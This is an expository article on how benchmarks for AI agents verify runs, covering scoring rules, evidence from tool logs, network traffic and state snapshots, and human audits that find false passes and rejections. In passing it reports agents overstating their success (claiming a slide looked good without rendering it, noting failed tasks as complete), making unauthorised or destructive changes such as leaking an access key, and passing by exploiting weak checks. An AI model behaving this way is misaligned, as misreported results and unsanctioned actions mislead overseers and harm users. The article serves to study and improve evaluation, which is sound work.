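Some of the published scores also don't come from exactly 100 tasks. GPT-5's score of 26.8% fits 26 passes in 97 tasks, and GPT-4o's 6.12% fits 6 in 98. A few runs probably produced no usable result and were left out of the count. Counting GPT-5's three missing tasks as failures would lower its score only to 26%.

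Reruns could affect scores more. Liu and colleagues' instructions let testers rerun selected tasks if some are "abnormal/failed" and then summarize the results. This is reasonable after a server crash, but if a tester reran every ordinary failure once and kept the better result, an agent with a 30% chance of passing each task would score 51% on average (1 − 0.7²). The instructions don't define which failures qualify, so a fair comparison of two models requires testers to apply the same rule to both.

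### Agents that don't look at the finished file

In many image and slide tasks, agents made a plausible edit and stopped without looking at the result, even though TOBench lets them do so. Liu and colleagues built a server whose tools export PowerPoint, Excel and Word files as images, so that an agent can inspect the layout and correct it.

One agent handled most of Leo's slide sensibly. It opened the photo and the logo, read the template's structure, generated the astronaut picture and looked at the result before using it. But it added a new text box 0.5 inches from the top of the slide instead of filling in the template's title box, which began at about 0.7 inches. It then extracted the slide's text, listed the shapes and confirmed that the files were in the folder. The extracted text still contained the template's "Welcome Title". The agent concluded that the presentation looked good and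 ended the run without rendering the slide, which had overlapping elements and formatting errors.

Liu and colleagues call this "pseudo-verification": checks that cannot show whether the visible result is right, such as confirming that a file exists or reading its dimensions. Other agents checked nothing, or inspected the source images but not the finished page. Verifiers can have the same weakness. A script that tested only whether `welcome_tv.pptx` existed and contained "Space Explorer" would have passed Leo's slide. A search for leftover template text, as in check 2 of the pseudocode, would have rejected the slide without a vision model, and rendering it would have shown the overlap.

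Looking at the result doesn't always help the agent catch mistakes. In another task, a software instructor wanted a written tutorial based on a 46-second video, with one screenshot for each of its two parts. The agent transcribed the audio, captured frames at 2 and 22 seconds, opened both images and judged them good. But it had failed to match the transcript to the video, and both frames were wrong.

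It is hard to know how common each fault is. Liu and colleagues say they sorted the failures manually, but their released scripts send the failed runs to Gemini 3 Pro for analysis. People may have checked or reorganized its labels afterwards. The categories also include failures the agent did not cause, such as an outage at an outside service. Unless testers rerun the affected tasks, these failures lower the agent's score as much as its own mistakes do.

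### What one pass or fail hides

Gemini 3 Pro counted 28 chairs in the wedding plan instead of 27, which made the budget $220 instead of $215. The workbook was otherwise close to the user's request, with the right prices and working formulas. In another task, MiniMax M2.5 had to investigate a complaint about a food courier. It checked only one frame per ten seconds of video, missed the courier throwing the food, and reported no evidence of aggressive behavior. Both runs score zero, although a user could fix the budget in seconds and the mistaken report might lead to a customer being denied a refund.

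Requiring an agent to pass every check still makes sense for work that someone will use without reviewing it. A lease with one misplaced signature is not two-thirds as useful as a correct one, and partial credit can make an agent look capable when it rarely completes a task. But the rule makes a task's difficulty depend on how many checks its verifier contains. If an agent meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 59% of tasks with five checks, 35% with ten and 21% with fifteen. A low score on the hard tasks might therefore reflect harder requirements or just more of them.

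The strict rule also makes the hard tasks nearly useless for comparing these models, since none passed more than three of the 23. One agent may have met nearly every requirement in the tasks it failed, while another met hardly any. The verifiers already return separate results that would show this difference, so publishing the share of checks passed alongside the score would take little extra work. Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)*, which tests how models use tools to examine images, reports both the share of tasks on which a model meets every critical criterion and a partial-credit score.

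Running each task only once also doesn't measure how consistent an agent is. An agent that always passes the same 41 of 100 tasks and one with a 41% chance of passing each task would both average 41%. *E-Bench* gives no partial credit either, but it runs each task three times and also reports how often all three attempts succeed. On that measure, the consistent agent would still score 41%, while the other would average about 7% (0.41³). Microsoft ran 20 trials per task.

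### How far to trust the verdicts

Liu and colleagues admit that their verifiers are noisy, since code can miss subtle failures and multimodal judges may introduce bias. They don't quantify either problem. The human audit of the scripts should remove some faults before testing begins, but it doesn't measure how often the verifiers agree with people about agents' work. Scale Labs, by contrast, publishes agreement figures for its model judge, separately for objective and subjective criteria.

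Even modest verifier errors would matter at this level of performance. If the verifiers wrongly rejected 10% of good runs and wrongly accepted 2% of bad ones, a measured score of 41% would correspond to a true success rate of about 44%. If the two error rates were swapped, the true rate would be about 35%. The results cover 18 models on about 100 tasks each, which gives about 1,800 runs to sample for human grading.

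The human score provides a little indirect evidence about the verifiers' accuracy. If the same verifiers graded the people's work, they failed only six runs in a hundred, so they wrongly rejected at most six. False rejections would then be rare, at least for work done the way people do it. The score provides almost no evidence about false acceptances, because people who do most tasks correctly produce few bad runs on which to test a verifier.

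Liu and colleagues use Gemini 3 Pro as both the model judge and the simulated user, and tell testers not to change it. Using the same judge for every agent is better than letting each tester choose one. But Gemini 3 Pro is also one of the agents under test, and it might give higher scores to slides or images that resemble its own. It tied for second place, which doesn't settle whether the bias exists. One way to check would be to grade the same finished files with another company's model and see whether Gemini's score falls more than the others'.

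## How trustworthy records of a run are collected

A verifier that reads a tool log or a workspace relies on whatever program recorded them. Many agents can run shell commands and write files, so an agent could create a file called `tests_passed.log` without running any tests. Better evidence comes from something the agent doesn't control, such as the service that received its requests or a program that copies the database after the agent has stopped.

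### Claw-Eval's three sources of evidence

The benchmark *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects such records for every run of its 300 tasks. In 161 tasks, the agent does practical work, often with services such as email, calendars and customer records. Another 101 involve videos, documents, images or web pages, and 38 are consultations with a simulated user who reveals important facts only if the agent asks. Each run has three phases: setup, execution and judging.

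During setup, the benchmark's software creates a sandbox, an isolated container that holds the task's files. Outside the sandbox, it starts mock versions of any services the task needs. Each service records every request it receives, including the parameters, in its own log.

During execution, the agent can act only through tools. Eleven are built in, including tools for running commands, editing files and searching the web. The mock services provide the rest. The software records each call and its result outside the sandbox.

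Judging starts only after the agent has stopped. The software then copies the grading scripts and reference answers into the sandbox, runs the checking commands that the task specifies, and collects the output files.

The verifier therefore receives an execution trace, the services' logs and a snapshot of what the agent left behind. The trace and the logs overlap but can differ. If a connection drops just after a mail service has sent an email, the trace contains an error while the service's log contains the email. The agent may then wrongly report a failure, or try again and send the email twice.

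Ye and colleagues split the tasks into 2,159 rubric items, about seven per task. Code checks the items that have a definite answer, such as whether a file contains certain fields, and a model judge scores the rest. Human auditors reviewed 180 of the tasks with model-judged items and concluded that in 175 the criteria relied on evidence the grader had.

The snapshot covers only the files and commands that the task writer specified. If an agent deleted a file in another folder, the trace might contain the command, but no check would fail unless someone had written one to catch the deletion.

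### A score that one violation sets to zero

Claw-Eval gives each run a score between 0 and 1:

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Completion is the weighted result of the rubric items. Robustness measures recovery from errors that the software can inject at random, such as a "too many requests" error from a service. It is the share of affected tools that later give the agent a successful response, or 1 if no errors were injected. Safety is 0 if the agent took a forbidden action and 1 otherwise.

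In one task, the agent has to find when a person in an eight-minute video operates a machine next to a white wall. It must also crop a frame so that a passing subject, in this case a dog, is in the center. The correct interval is 303 to 305 seconds, and the agent answered 304 to 307. The two intervals share one second and together span four, so this part scores 0.25. The model judge gave the crop 0.5 because the dog was visible but off-center. The image file existed, which scores 1. With weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1:

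completion = 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.45

score = 1 × (0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.56

A run must score at least 0.75 to pass, so this one failed. If the agent had also taken a forbidden action, the score would have been 0 × 0.56 = 0.

Ye and colleagues injected no errors in their main experiments, so every run received the full 0.2 for robustness. An agent that did nothing and broke no rules would score at least 0.2, and completing 69% of the weighted items was enough to pass. Passing Claw-Eval is therefore a weaker result than passing TOBench, which requires every check to succeed.

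The safety term comes from 125 rules across 86 tasks. Each rule forbids an action unless the task meets some condition. For example, an agent may not close a support ticket before anyone has solved the problem. Code checks the tool calls and the services' logs against the rules, and this check caught many violations that a model judge reading the transcript missed. In one task, the agent gets an email request to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list has three people of that name. An agent that messages any of them without asking first scores zero, and nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three attempts.

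The rule treats a misdirected meeting reminder and a leaked password the same. Ye and colleagues chose this deliberately because they consider an agent that takes even one forbidden irreversible action unfit for deployment. They also record the type of each violation, so anyone who disagrees can apply graded penalties to the published data. A harder problem is that such rules cover only the actions someone thought to forbid, and 214 of the tasks have no such rules.

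### Requests that leave the browser

The only tool log for an agent that uses a web browser may be a list of clicks and keystrokes. WebArena's original programs often looked for an element on the finished page, a check that can fail when the site's layout changes. *WebArena Verified* (El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) is an audited revision of WebArena whose verifiers read the browser's network traffic instead. When an agent opens a page or submits a form, the browser sends a request, and the site's server answers with a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page. Browser automation software can save these exchanges in a standard format called HTTP Archive (HAR).

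In an example from ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, part of the benchmark's documentation, the agent must open the page for product 123. The traffic shows a visit to the home page, then a search, then `/products/123`. The run passes because the last page request has the right address and a status of 200. For a task that changes something, the check looks for the request that submitted the form and can check the data in it. Developers can correct a faulty check and regrade saved traffic without running the agent again.

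The verifier also requires the agent to state what kind of action it took and whether it succeeded. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* notes explain that without this requirement, an agent that ran out of steps while it happened to be on the right page would pass. To pass such navigation tasks, the agent must make this statement and the traffic must support it. *Environment Maps* (2026) reports that custom checks like WebArena's passed some runs with formatting errors or invented results that a full inspection of the traffic exposed.

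A request shows what the agent tried to do but is only indirect evidence of what happened on the server. A status code reveals many failures, such as a crash that returns 500, but some websites return 200 for a rejected form, with a page explaining what was wrong. ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* checks for status 200 by default, according to its documentation, so it could accept a submission that failed. It would also reject a successful post on WebArena's forum, which returns 302, a redirect to another page, so the task writer has to know how each form behaves.

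The check normally examines only the most recent matching request, so an agent that published the same post twice would pass, as would one that published it and then deleted it through a different address. The traffic also can't show colors, layout or changes that happen entirely inside the browser. For example, if a page sorts a table without contacting the server, there is no request to check.

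A correct run can also fail a check on network traffic. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Baya, an agent that writes a program to call a website's functions directly. Baya can create the right forum post without sending the expected form request, so the check would reject it. Chow and colleagues graded Baya by the resulting state of the site or by the information it returned. For tasks that originally required a particular final web address, they found content unique to that page and required the agent to report it.

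### Replaying the logged calls

If a tool log is complete, a verifier can reconstruct the final state even when nobody saved it. It starts a fresh copy of the environment, repeats the logged calls in order and inspects the result. Chen used this method to correct the inflated τ-bench scores.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, use replay for every verdict in EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop. A run passes if the final state meets the goal, the answer contains the required facts and nothing outside the goal has changed. The agent must also have obeyed three rules:

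- It gets the user's confirmation before every destructive call.
- It never repeats a call that would duplicate something, such as creating an event.
- It reads a record before changing it.

Every tool has a label, so the program can check these rules without separate code for each task. The label shows whether the tool only computes, reads, writes or destroys, whether repeating it is harmless, and which records it touches. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients may already have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. Before any additional training, the small model Qwen3-4B made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation in 498 tasks and changed unrelated records in 10% of the tasks.

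*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) replays only the writes that succeeded and compares them with an explicit list of what the user authorized. For example, if a user asks an agent to move a meeting, the task writer has to decide whether the list also allows the agent to edit the description, notify the guests or update a related support ticket.

Replay works only if the copy responds as the original did. Suppose an agent creates a calendar event that receives the number 417 and then moves event 417 to Friday. If the copy numbers the new event 512, the second call will fail or move a different meeting. EffectWorld avoids such mismatches by generating its data from a fixed seed, a stored number that reproduces the same data each time, but a live website with other users can't guarantee the same responses. Replay also misses unlogged changes. If the agent edited the database through an unlogged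 script, the copy would lack those edits, and the verifier would grade a different state from the one the agent produced.

### What happened, what is on screen and what is stored

A desktop or phone app can show a change that it never saved. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, therefore distinguish three views of a task's state. Their verifier is itself an agent: a language model decides what to inspect, and fixed rules turn its findings into a verdict. For a request to write and save a note, the three views could show the following:

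| View | Source | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Recorded screenshots, actions and reasoning | The agent typed the text and pressed Save | Whether saving worked |
| Surface | A new screenshot or a list of elements on the current screen | The text appears in the editor | Whether it will still be there after a restart |
| Persisted state | Files, databases and stored settings | The saved file contains the text | Which steps the agent took, and how the note looks on screen |

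Sun and colleagues also separate attested evidence, which is an observation of the task's state, from asserted evidence, which records what the agent intended or claimed. The agent's statement "I saved the note" is asserted evidence, and so is a screenshot from just before it pressed Save. A verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but can't use it to establish that the agent met a requirement. The verifier therefore has to account for whether each screenshot came before or after the action next to it in the recording, which differs between datasets.

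When the verifier has access to the machine, one attested reading of stored data is enough to mark a requirement as met. Marking it as unmet takes two separate readings that agree, because a single failed search may only mean that the verifier looked in the wrong folder. If the evidence meets neither standard, the verifier can abstain. It abstained on 18% of runs in a set of Android tasks, 22% in a desktop set and 30% in a set using scientific software. Someone who needs a verdict on every run must either grade the abstentions another way or count them as failures, as Sun and colleagues do when calculating accuracy.

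The verifier must not change what it inspects. Sun and colleagues let it run only approved read commands, and they compare a digest (a short code computed from the stored data) from before and after each set of checks. The command that reads the clipboard disturbs the screen, so it runs last. On Android, the software also saves the device's state at the end of the run so every later check starts from the same point.

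This much access is easy to arrange on a test device. Sun and colleagues' software, for example, has full administrator rights on a simulated phone. A company checking an agent's work in someone else's web app may see little more than the screen. If the check is done later from a recording, the state the run left behind can be inspected only if someone saved it.

### Comparing everything before and after

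A verifier needs a record from before the run to tell whether an agent added a contact or the contact already existed. On Android, VeriCUA therefore saves the apps' storage at the start of the run. Complete snapshots from before and after the run also show changes that nobody requested, like the cancelled booking in the refund example.

A log is a poor substitute for checking the platform's final state. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes an audit of the state-changing requests in 5,825 runs. On tasks that only asked for information, an agent using a command line made changes in 9 of 465 runs, and one using prepared tools did so in 2 of 466. The audit had to exclude web agents because, in their logs, a click that submits a form looks the same as one that opens a menu. For the other agents, the logs showed what they had requested and how the platform had replied,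 but not what the platform finally contained.

In Agent-Diff, Pysklo and colleagues write the expected changes as assertions, each specifying the kind of change, the table, the values and the number of rows. For the $120 refund, an assertion could require exactly one added row in the refunds table, with booking B7 and the right amount, so a run that issued the refund twice would fail. Unlike Claw-Eval's safety rules, this method doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent might break.

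*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) shows how much a narrower check can miss. On one task involving a change request, three models made a total of 20 damaging edits. In 18 cases, they left the request's status alone but changed other fields, such as its description, closing notes or implementation plan. The benchmark's own verifier read only the fields named in the goal, so it counted all 18 runs as successes.

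AppWorld, a benchmark that Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to catch such collateral damage. *ProST* (2025) describes it as a simulation of nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail and Venmo, with 101 database tables and about 100 users. Its 750 tasks come with handwritten assertions about the final database. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, these tests also catch unintended changes, so an agent can fail even if it did everything the user asked.

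The comparison itself may contain errors. For *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), researchers damaged each type of database before the experiment to confirm that their program would detect the damage. They compared permissions, settings and data expiry times as well as the data, since an agent could leave every row intact and still give the wrong person access. After the agent finished, they ran each database's recovery procedure to separate permanent losses from those an administrator could undo.

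Snapshots taken before and after a run can't show what happened in between. If an agent makes a confidential folder public, downloads a file through the link and makes the folder private again, the folder's settings end up the same as they started. Copying data out of a database doesn't change the database either. The database researchers had planned to measure whether agents copied protected rows into their output, but their scoring program didn't check for this.

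*WebPageBench* (2026) covers intermediate steps by having the web interface record events and their details during the run. This would catch the temporarily public folder if the interface recorded changes to sharing settings. But the developers have to build the recording into the interface, so the method is hard to use on a website they don't control.

### Desktop tasks in 2026

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails. Its developers host 31 websites so they can control each site's starting state and inspect its final state. The verifier tests the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task and awards partial credit. Most checkpoints are code, and model judges account for 11.53% of the total score. The order of the agent's steps doesn't affect the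 score.

Some tasks change while the agent is working, for instance when a new email adds a requirement. A full before-and-after comparison would list that email as a difference, so the verifier would have to attribute it to the benchmark rather than the agent.

OSWorld 2.0 instead has separate side-effect checks for a subset of its tasks. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab as requested, but included a file containing a secret access key. In another, an agent with about 398 megabytes of disk space left downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. A comparison of all files would list both the key and the audio, but it would not flag either as a problem if the task writer had allowed any new files in the uploaded project and the download folder.

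## Human audits of string matching and state checks

A verifier can return the wrong verdict even when its records are complete and trustworthy, for instance because its author stored a wrong answer or overlooked a second correct solution. Researchers can measure how often this happens by having people judge whether the agent did the task in runs a benchmark has already scored, then counting the disagreements. The results depend heavily on which runs they review. Two audits published in 2026 covered only runs scored as failures, so they could find false rejections but not false acceptances.

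### Failed runs that people would have passed

In July 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues published *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, an audit of 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, tests agents on a virtual desktop. The other four, WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench and WorkArena, test them in a browser. VisualWebArena's tasks depend on images, AssistantBench's questions require searching the live web, and WorkArena's tasks include filling in forms and ordering items in ServiceNow's office software. The browser runs came from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a collection assembled to test model judges.

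Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled every run. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of them: the 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure, and 30 on which they agreed. The other 46 runs kept the label both models gave, so the results combine human and model judgments. Both models and both groups saw the agent's reasoning, its actions and screenshots of its steps, but not the databases behind the pages.

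Of the 150 fail verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Sixteen of these (10.7% of the sample) were false rejections, where the agent had done the task. The other seven (4.7%) came from broken tasks, which the agent could not have completed in its environment. Another five runs lacked the evidence for a clear label.

| Benchmark | What its program checks | Failed runs audited | False rejections | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
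|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the desktop and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer, web address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | Answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | Database records and their fields | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |

In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed the five of the top ten posts about books that recommended a single book, but the benchmark marked it as a failure. The eight solutions rejected in OSWorld were valid, but the state checks did not allow for them. One OSWorld task also required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. In an AssistantBench task, an agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots,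 from another.

The samples for each benchmark are small. Five wrong verdicts in 23 WebArena runs are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 42%, so the order of the benchmarks in the table means little. The overall figure also depends on who judges. On the 104 runs that every judge labelled, Claude Sonnet marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one group of people 13.5%, and the other group 20.2%. The published interval accounts only for sample size, not for this disagreement.

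Judges' labels also depend on the evidence they are given. When the models labelled the runs without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false rejections instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. An audit based on less complete records would have made the benchmarks look more accurate.

The 15.3% is a share of failures, not of all verdicts, so it doesn't directly show how far off a benchmark's score is. Gan, He and colleagues measured this error in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026), which covers a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. They ran GPT-5.5 on all of them in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without a written guide to the procedure. A guide might explain which report to open and how to set its dates. In every setting, the agent kept notes on what each action had achieved. People then reviewed the failed runs.

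| Setting | Passes according to the benchmark | Passes after review | Successes recovered | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guide | 49 | 58 | 9 | +5.45 points |
| 15 steps, guide | 49 | 61 | 12 | +7.27 points |
| 25 steps, no guide | 43 | 57 | 14 | +8.49 points |
| 25 steps, guide | 51 | 63 | 12 | +7.27 points |

Altogether, the reviewers overturned 47 of 468 failures, or 10%. That is close to the 10.7% false rejection rate in Dong and colleagues' mixed sample, but less than half the rate among their 23 WebArena runs.

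The corrections changed some comparisons between settings. According to the benchmark, the agent without a guide completed six fewer tasks when given ten extra steps, but after review the difference was one task. The guide seemed to make no difference at 15 steps, but by the reviewers' labels the agent completed three more tasks with it. With one run per task, these small differences may be chance, and even after correction neither of the guide's gains was statistically significant. Still, the benchmark's errors were as large as the effects that Gan and colleagues wanted to measure.

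The reviewers could overturn a failure only if the evidence showed that the agent had done the task. They gave most weight to the state of the website, then the screenshots, the result of each action, the final answer and finally the agent's notes. The agent was often too optimistic in its notes. In the best setting, 102 runs remained failures after review, and in seven of them the agent had noted that the task was 100% complete. In another case, the agent entered the right dates for a February sales report but never ran the report, so the reviewers upheld the failure.

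Gan and colleagues sent ambiguous cases to a second reviewer but did not report how often reviewers agreed. The reviewers also knew that the benchmark had marked every run they saw as a failure, which could have inclined them to look for mistakes in its grading.

The share of fail verdicts that were wrong in each audit might not hold for a better agent. Suppose a verifier rejects a fifth of good runs and accepts no bad ones. An agent that completes 30 of 100 tasks then receives 76 fail verdicts, of which 6 are wrong (8%). An agent that completes 80 receives 36, of which 16 are wrong (44%). The share rises because the better agent has more good runs to reject and fewer genuine failures. A fifth is realistic, since WebArena-Lite rejected between 15.5% and 24.6% of successful runs, depending on the setting, if all its passes were correct.

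### Reviewing passes as well as failures

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, published in July, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) reviewed runs regardless of the benchmark's verdict, so they could find both false passes and false failures. Their audit covers 496 runs on four tool-calling benchmarks. Three experts could see the request, every tool call and result, the changes in state and the agent's final response. They disagreed with the benchmark on 92 runs, or 18.5%.

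| Benchmark | How it grades | Agent | Runs | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Final database and required text | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL v4 | Form of the calls and state of a simulated system | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | A model judge looks for expected claims in the answer | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judge reads the run | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

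The programs that grade τ²-bench and BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, account for 51 of the 92 disagreements. Vaghasiya and colleagues give the direction only for τ²-bench, where eight were false rejections and three were false acceptances. Correcting all 11 would raise the agent's score by only five passes, or about 4.5 percentage points, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

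In one of the false rejections, the user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two other reservations remained, costing $402 and $306. The agent made all five expected tool calls, left the database in the expected state and reported a total of $708. The benchmark failed it because its response did not contain "1628", a total that included the reservations the user was cancelling. (Vaghasiya and colleagues list this case under τ²-bench's retail tasks, although it concerns flights.)

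A more tolerant match would not have helped, because the stored number was wrong. Converting the response to a number would still have given 708, and a model judge told to expect 1,628 would probably have rejected it too. An agent that made the same mistake as the annotator would have passed. Someone has to recalculate the total from the user's request to find the error.

The opposite error occurred when a user asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. This left the database unchanged, and since no check required a return, the benchmark passed the run.

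For BFCL, Vaghasiya and colleagues looked more closely at 50 multi-turn tasks. The benchmark failed 25 runs and labeled 20 of them as mismatches in the simulated system's state. That label covered agents that had omitted a required action, but also differences in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the task. Some comparisons covered a whole object when the user had asked to change only part of it.

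The differences between benchmarks are hard to interpret because the audit tested only one agent on each, and not the same agent throughout. A different agent could change a benchmark's error rate, as in the earlier example of two agents that write "$120" differently. The experts spent 89 hours on the review, or just under 11 minutes per run. If all three read every run, each spent an average of about three and a half minutes on it, which isn't much for a long run with many database changes. Vaghasiya and colleagues introduce their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, in the same paper, so they had an interest in finding faults in the others.

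### Agents that do nothing, and a checklist

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues inspected the papers and code of ten benchmarks for weaknesses, rather than asking people to re-grade ordinary runs. They then designed experiments to confirm the weaknesses, some of which used trivial agents that could pass only by exploiting a fault.

An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o. It also passed 6% of the retail tasks. A second agent, which printed the entire database in its answer, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. It passed more than the first because some required strings were copied from the database, and the benchmark checked only that they were present, not whether the answer also contained anything it shouldn't.

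The trivial agent shows how much of the τ-bench score an agent can get without any skill. It does not show how many of real agents' passes are undeserved, because an agent that reads the policy and correctly refuses to change a non-refundable ticket also leaves the database unchanged, and should pass. These figures therefore do not mean that every agent's score is 38 points too high.

For WebArena, Zhu and colleagues estimate that faulty matching overstated success by 1.4% to 5.2%. Some tasks accept an answer that contains the right text among irrelevant text, and the model judge accepts an empty reply when the expected answer is "N/A". The judge also made an arithmetic error on a question that asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The expected answer is 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an agent's answer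 of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which adds up to 53.

A check on a log can be just as easy to fool. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. In one type of attack, the attacker makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is right, and measures the delay. The verifier looked for a `SLEEP` command in the database's log, but the command could appear there without running, so agents could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. This flaw overstated their success by 32.5 percentage points until the developers fixed the check.

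Some faults made scores too low. In OSWorld's Chrome section, 13 of 46 tasks no longer worked because live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. Zhu and colleagues report that this understated one agent's success rate by 28 percentage points. That looks more like the largest possible loss than a measured one, because 13 of 46 is also 28% and the agent might have failed some of those tasks anyway.

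From their own experience, other people's published problems and established practice in software testing, Zhu and colleagues compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers the design of tasks, the grading of outcomes and the reporting of results. Eight of its items concern the matching of strings and states. The table also shows how they rated three benchmarks:

| Item | Requirement | τ-bench | WebArena | OSWorld |
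|---|---|---|---|---|
| O.a.1 | Accept expressions that mean the same as the stored answer | Met | Met | – |
| O.a.2 | Allow for redundant words | Met | Met | – |
| O.b.1 | Handle negation, such as "not" | Not met | Not met | – |
| O.b.2 | Resist answers that list every possibility | Not met | Not met | – |
| O.b.3 | Use answers too complex to guess | Not met | Not met | – |
| O.g.1 | Include every state that a successful run can reach | Met | Met | Met |
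| O.g.2 | Check both relevant and irrelevant parts of the state | Met | Not met | Not met |
| O.g.3 | Require a state too complex to reach by trivial changes | Not met | Met | Met |

Some of the favorable ratings conflict with other audits' findings. WebArena meets O.a.2 in the table, yet Lù and colleagues give an example in which it rejected a full-sentence answer naming Acadia National Park because it required an exact match with the name alone. OSWorld meets O.g.1, yet Dong and colleagues found eight runs in which it rejected valid solutions. Zhu and colleagues based both ratings on how the benchmarks' papers describe the grading. Developers can use a checklist to learn what to look for, but they need real runs to find the correct answers and final states they didn't think of.

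A do-nothing agent is easier to guard against when the task requires a change. The validators in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* check the state before and after the run, so a task can't pass if the agent does nothing. This would expose a "create a project" task whose project already existed. It does not help when the agent should refuse. For those tasks, the verifier has to check that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer that the policy forbids the change.

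### How matches go wrong

Across these audits, the errors fall into nine types:

| Error in the check | Usual wrong verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording too strict | False rejection | Rejecting a sentence that names Acadia National Park |
| Wording too loose | False acceptance | Accepting an answer that contains the whole database |
| Wrong stored value | False rejection | Requiring 1628 when the right total is 708 |
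| Only one of several correct states stored | False rejection | Rejecting an alternative solution in OSWorld |
| Irrelevant details compared | False rejection | Rejecting a difference in punctuation in BFCL |
| Unwanted changes not compared | False acceptance | Accepting a correct refund from an agent that also cancelled another booking |
| Unchanged state accepted without further evidence | False acceptance | Accepting a transfer to a human in place of two returns |
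| A trace mistaken for the event | False acceptance | Finding `SLEEP` in a log when the command never ran |
| One path required | False rejection | Rejecting an agent that found the right order through a different search |

Vaghasiya and colleagues use the term "trajectory lock-in" for requiring an agent to follow one path. Suppose a reference solution finds a customer by email address and then opens the latest order. An agent that searches by name and postcode makes a different call but opens the same order. A verifier that compares the calls with the reference will reject the run. Stopping a run too early can have a similar effect. BFCL ended some runs before the agent could correct an earlier mistake, so only agents that got everything right the first time could pass.

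But sometimes the path is part of the task, as when company policy requires an identity check before a refund. Dong and colleagues recommend that a verifier test exactly what the task statement declares. By that standard, it should check the order of the tool calls if the user or company policy requires it, but not just because the reference solution used that order.

### Why some audits find scores too low and others too high

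Whether an audit finds scores too low or too high depends largely on which runs it examines. Reviewers who see only failed runs can change failures to passes, so their corrections can only raise a score. Testing an agent that does nothing can only reveal passes that are too easy to get. Both kinds of audit can be right about the same benchmark, since it can fail some runs wrongly and pass others too easily.

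On WebArena, for example, human review raised the score in Gan and colleagues' best setting from 30.9% to 38.2%. If 5.2 percentage points of the original score were undeserved, the top of Zhu and colleagues' range, removing them would lower the corrected score to 33.0%, and the true correction would be about two points instead of seven. The two estimates come from different agents, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a corrected score is incomplete until someone has also reviewed the passes.

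The audits also differ on what counts as a failure. Gan and colleagues overturned failures caused only by an answer's format. Zhu and colleagues observe that users often specify a format, and they count ignoring it as a true failure. If a user asks for a number alone and the agent replies with a sentence containing the right number, a person would be satisfied, but a program that parses the reply as a number might crash. Whether the fail verdict is wrong depends on who or what will use the answer, so the task writer should specify this.

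Human reviewers can also accept runs that failed. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, an expert rechecked 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had labelled successful, and rejected eight. In one, the user wanted the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one showing a mobile screenshot. If reviewers overlook details like this when they re-grade a benchmark's failures, they will overturn some correct failure verdicts.

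### What WorkArena's result says about state checks

Dong and colleagues' audit found that none of the 24 WorkArena failures it examined had been marked wrongly. The benchmark's design helps explain this. *WorkArena* (2024) describes validation programs that query the database for the records the agent created and test whether their values are right, so the page layout and the wording of the agent's last message don't affect the result. The developers also wrote a program that completes each task, which shows that the task is possible. When ServiceNow updates its software, they can rerun this program to find tasks that no longer work.

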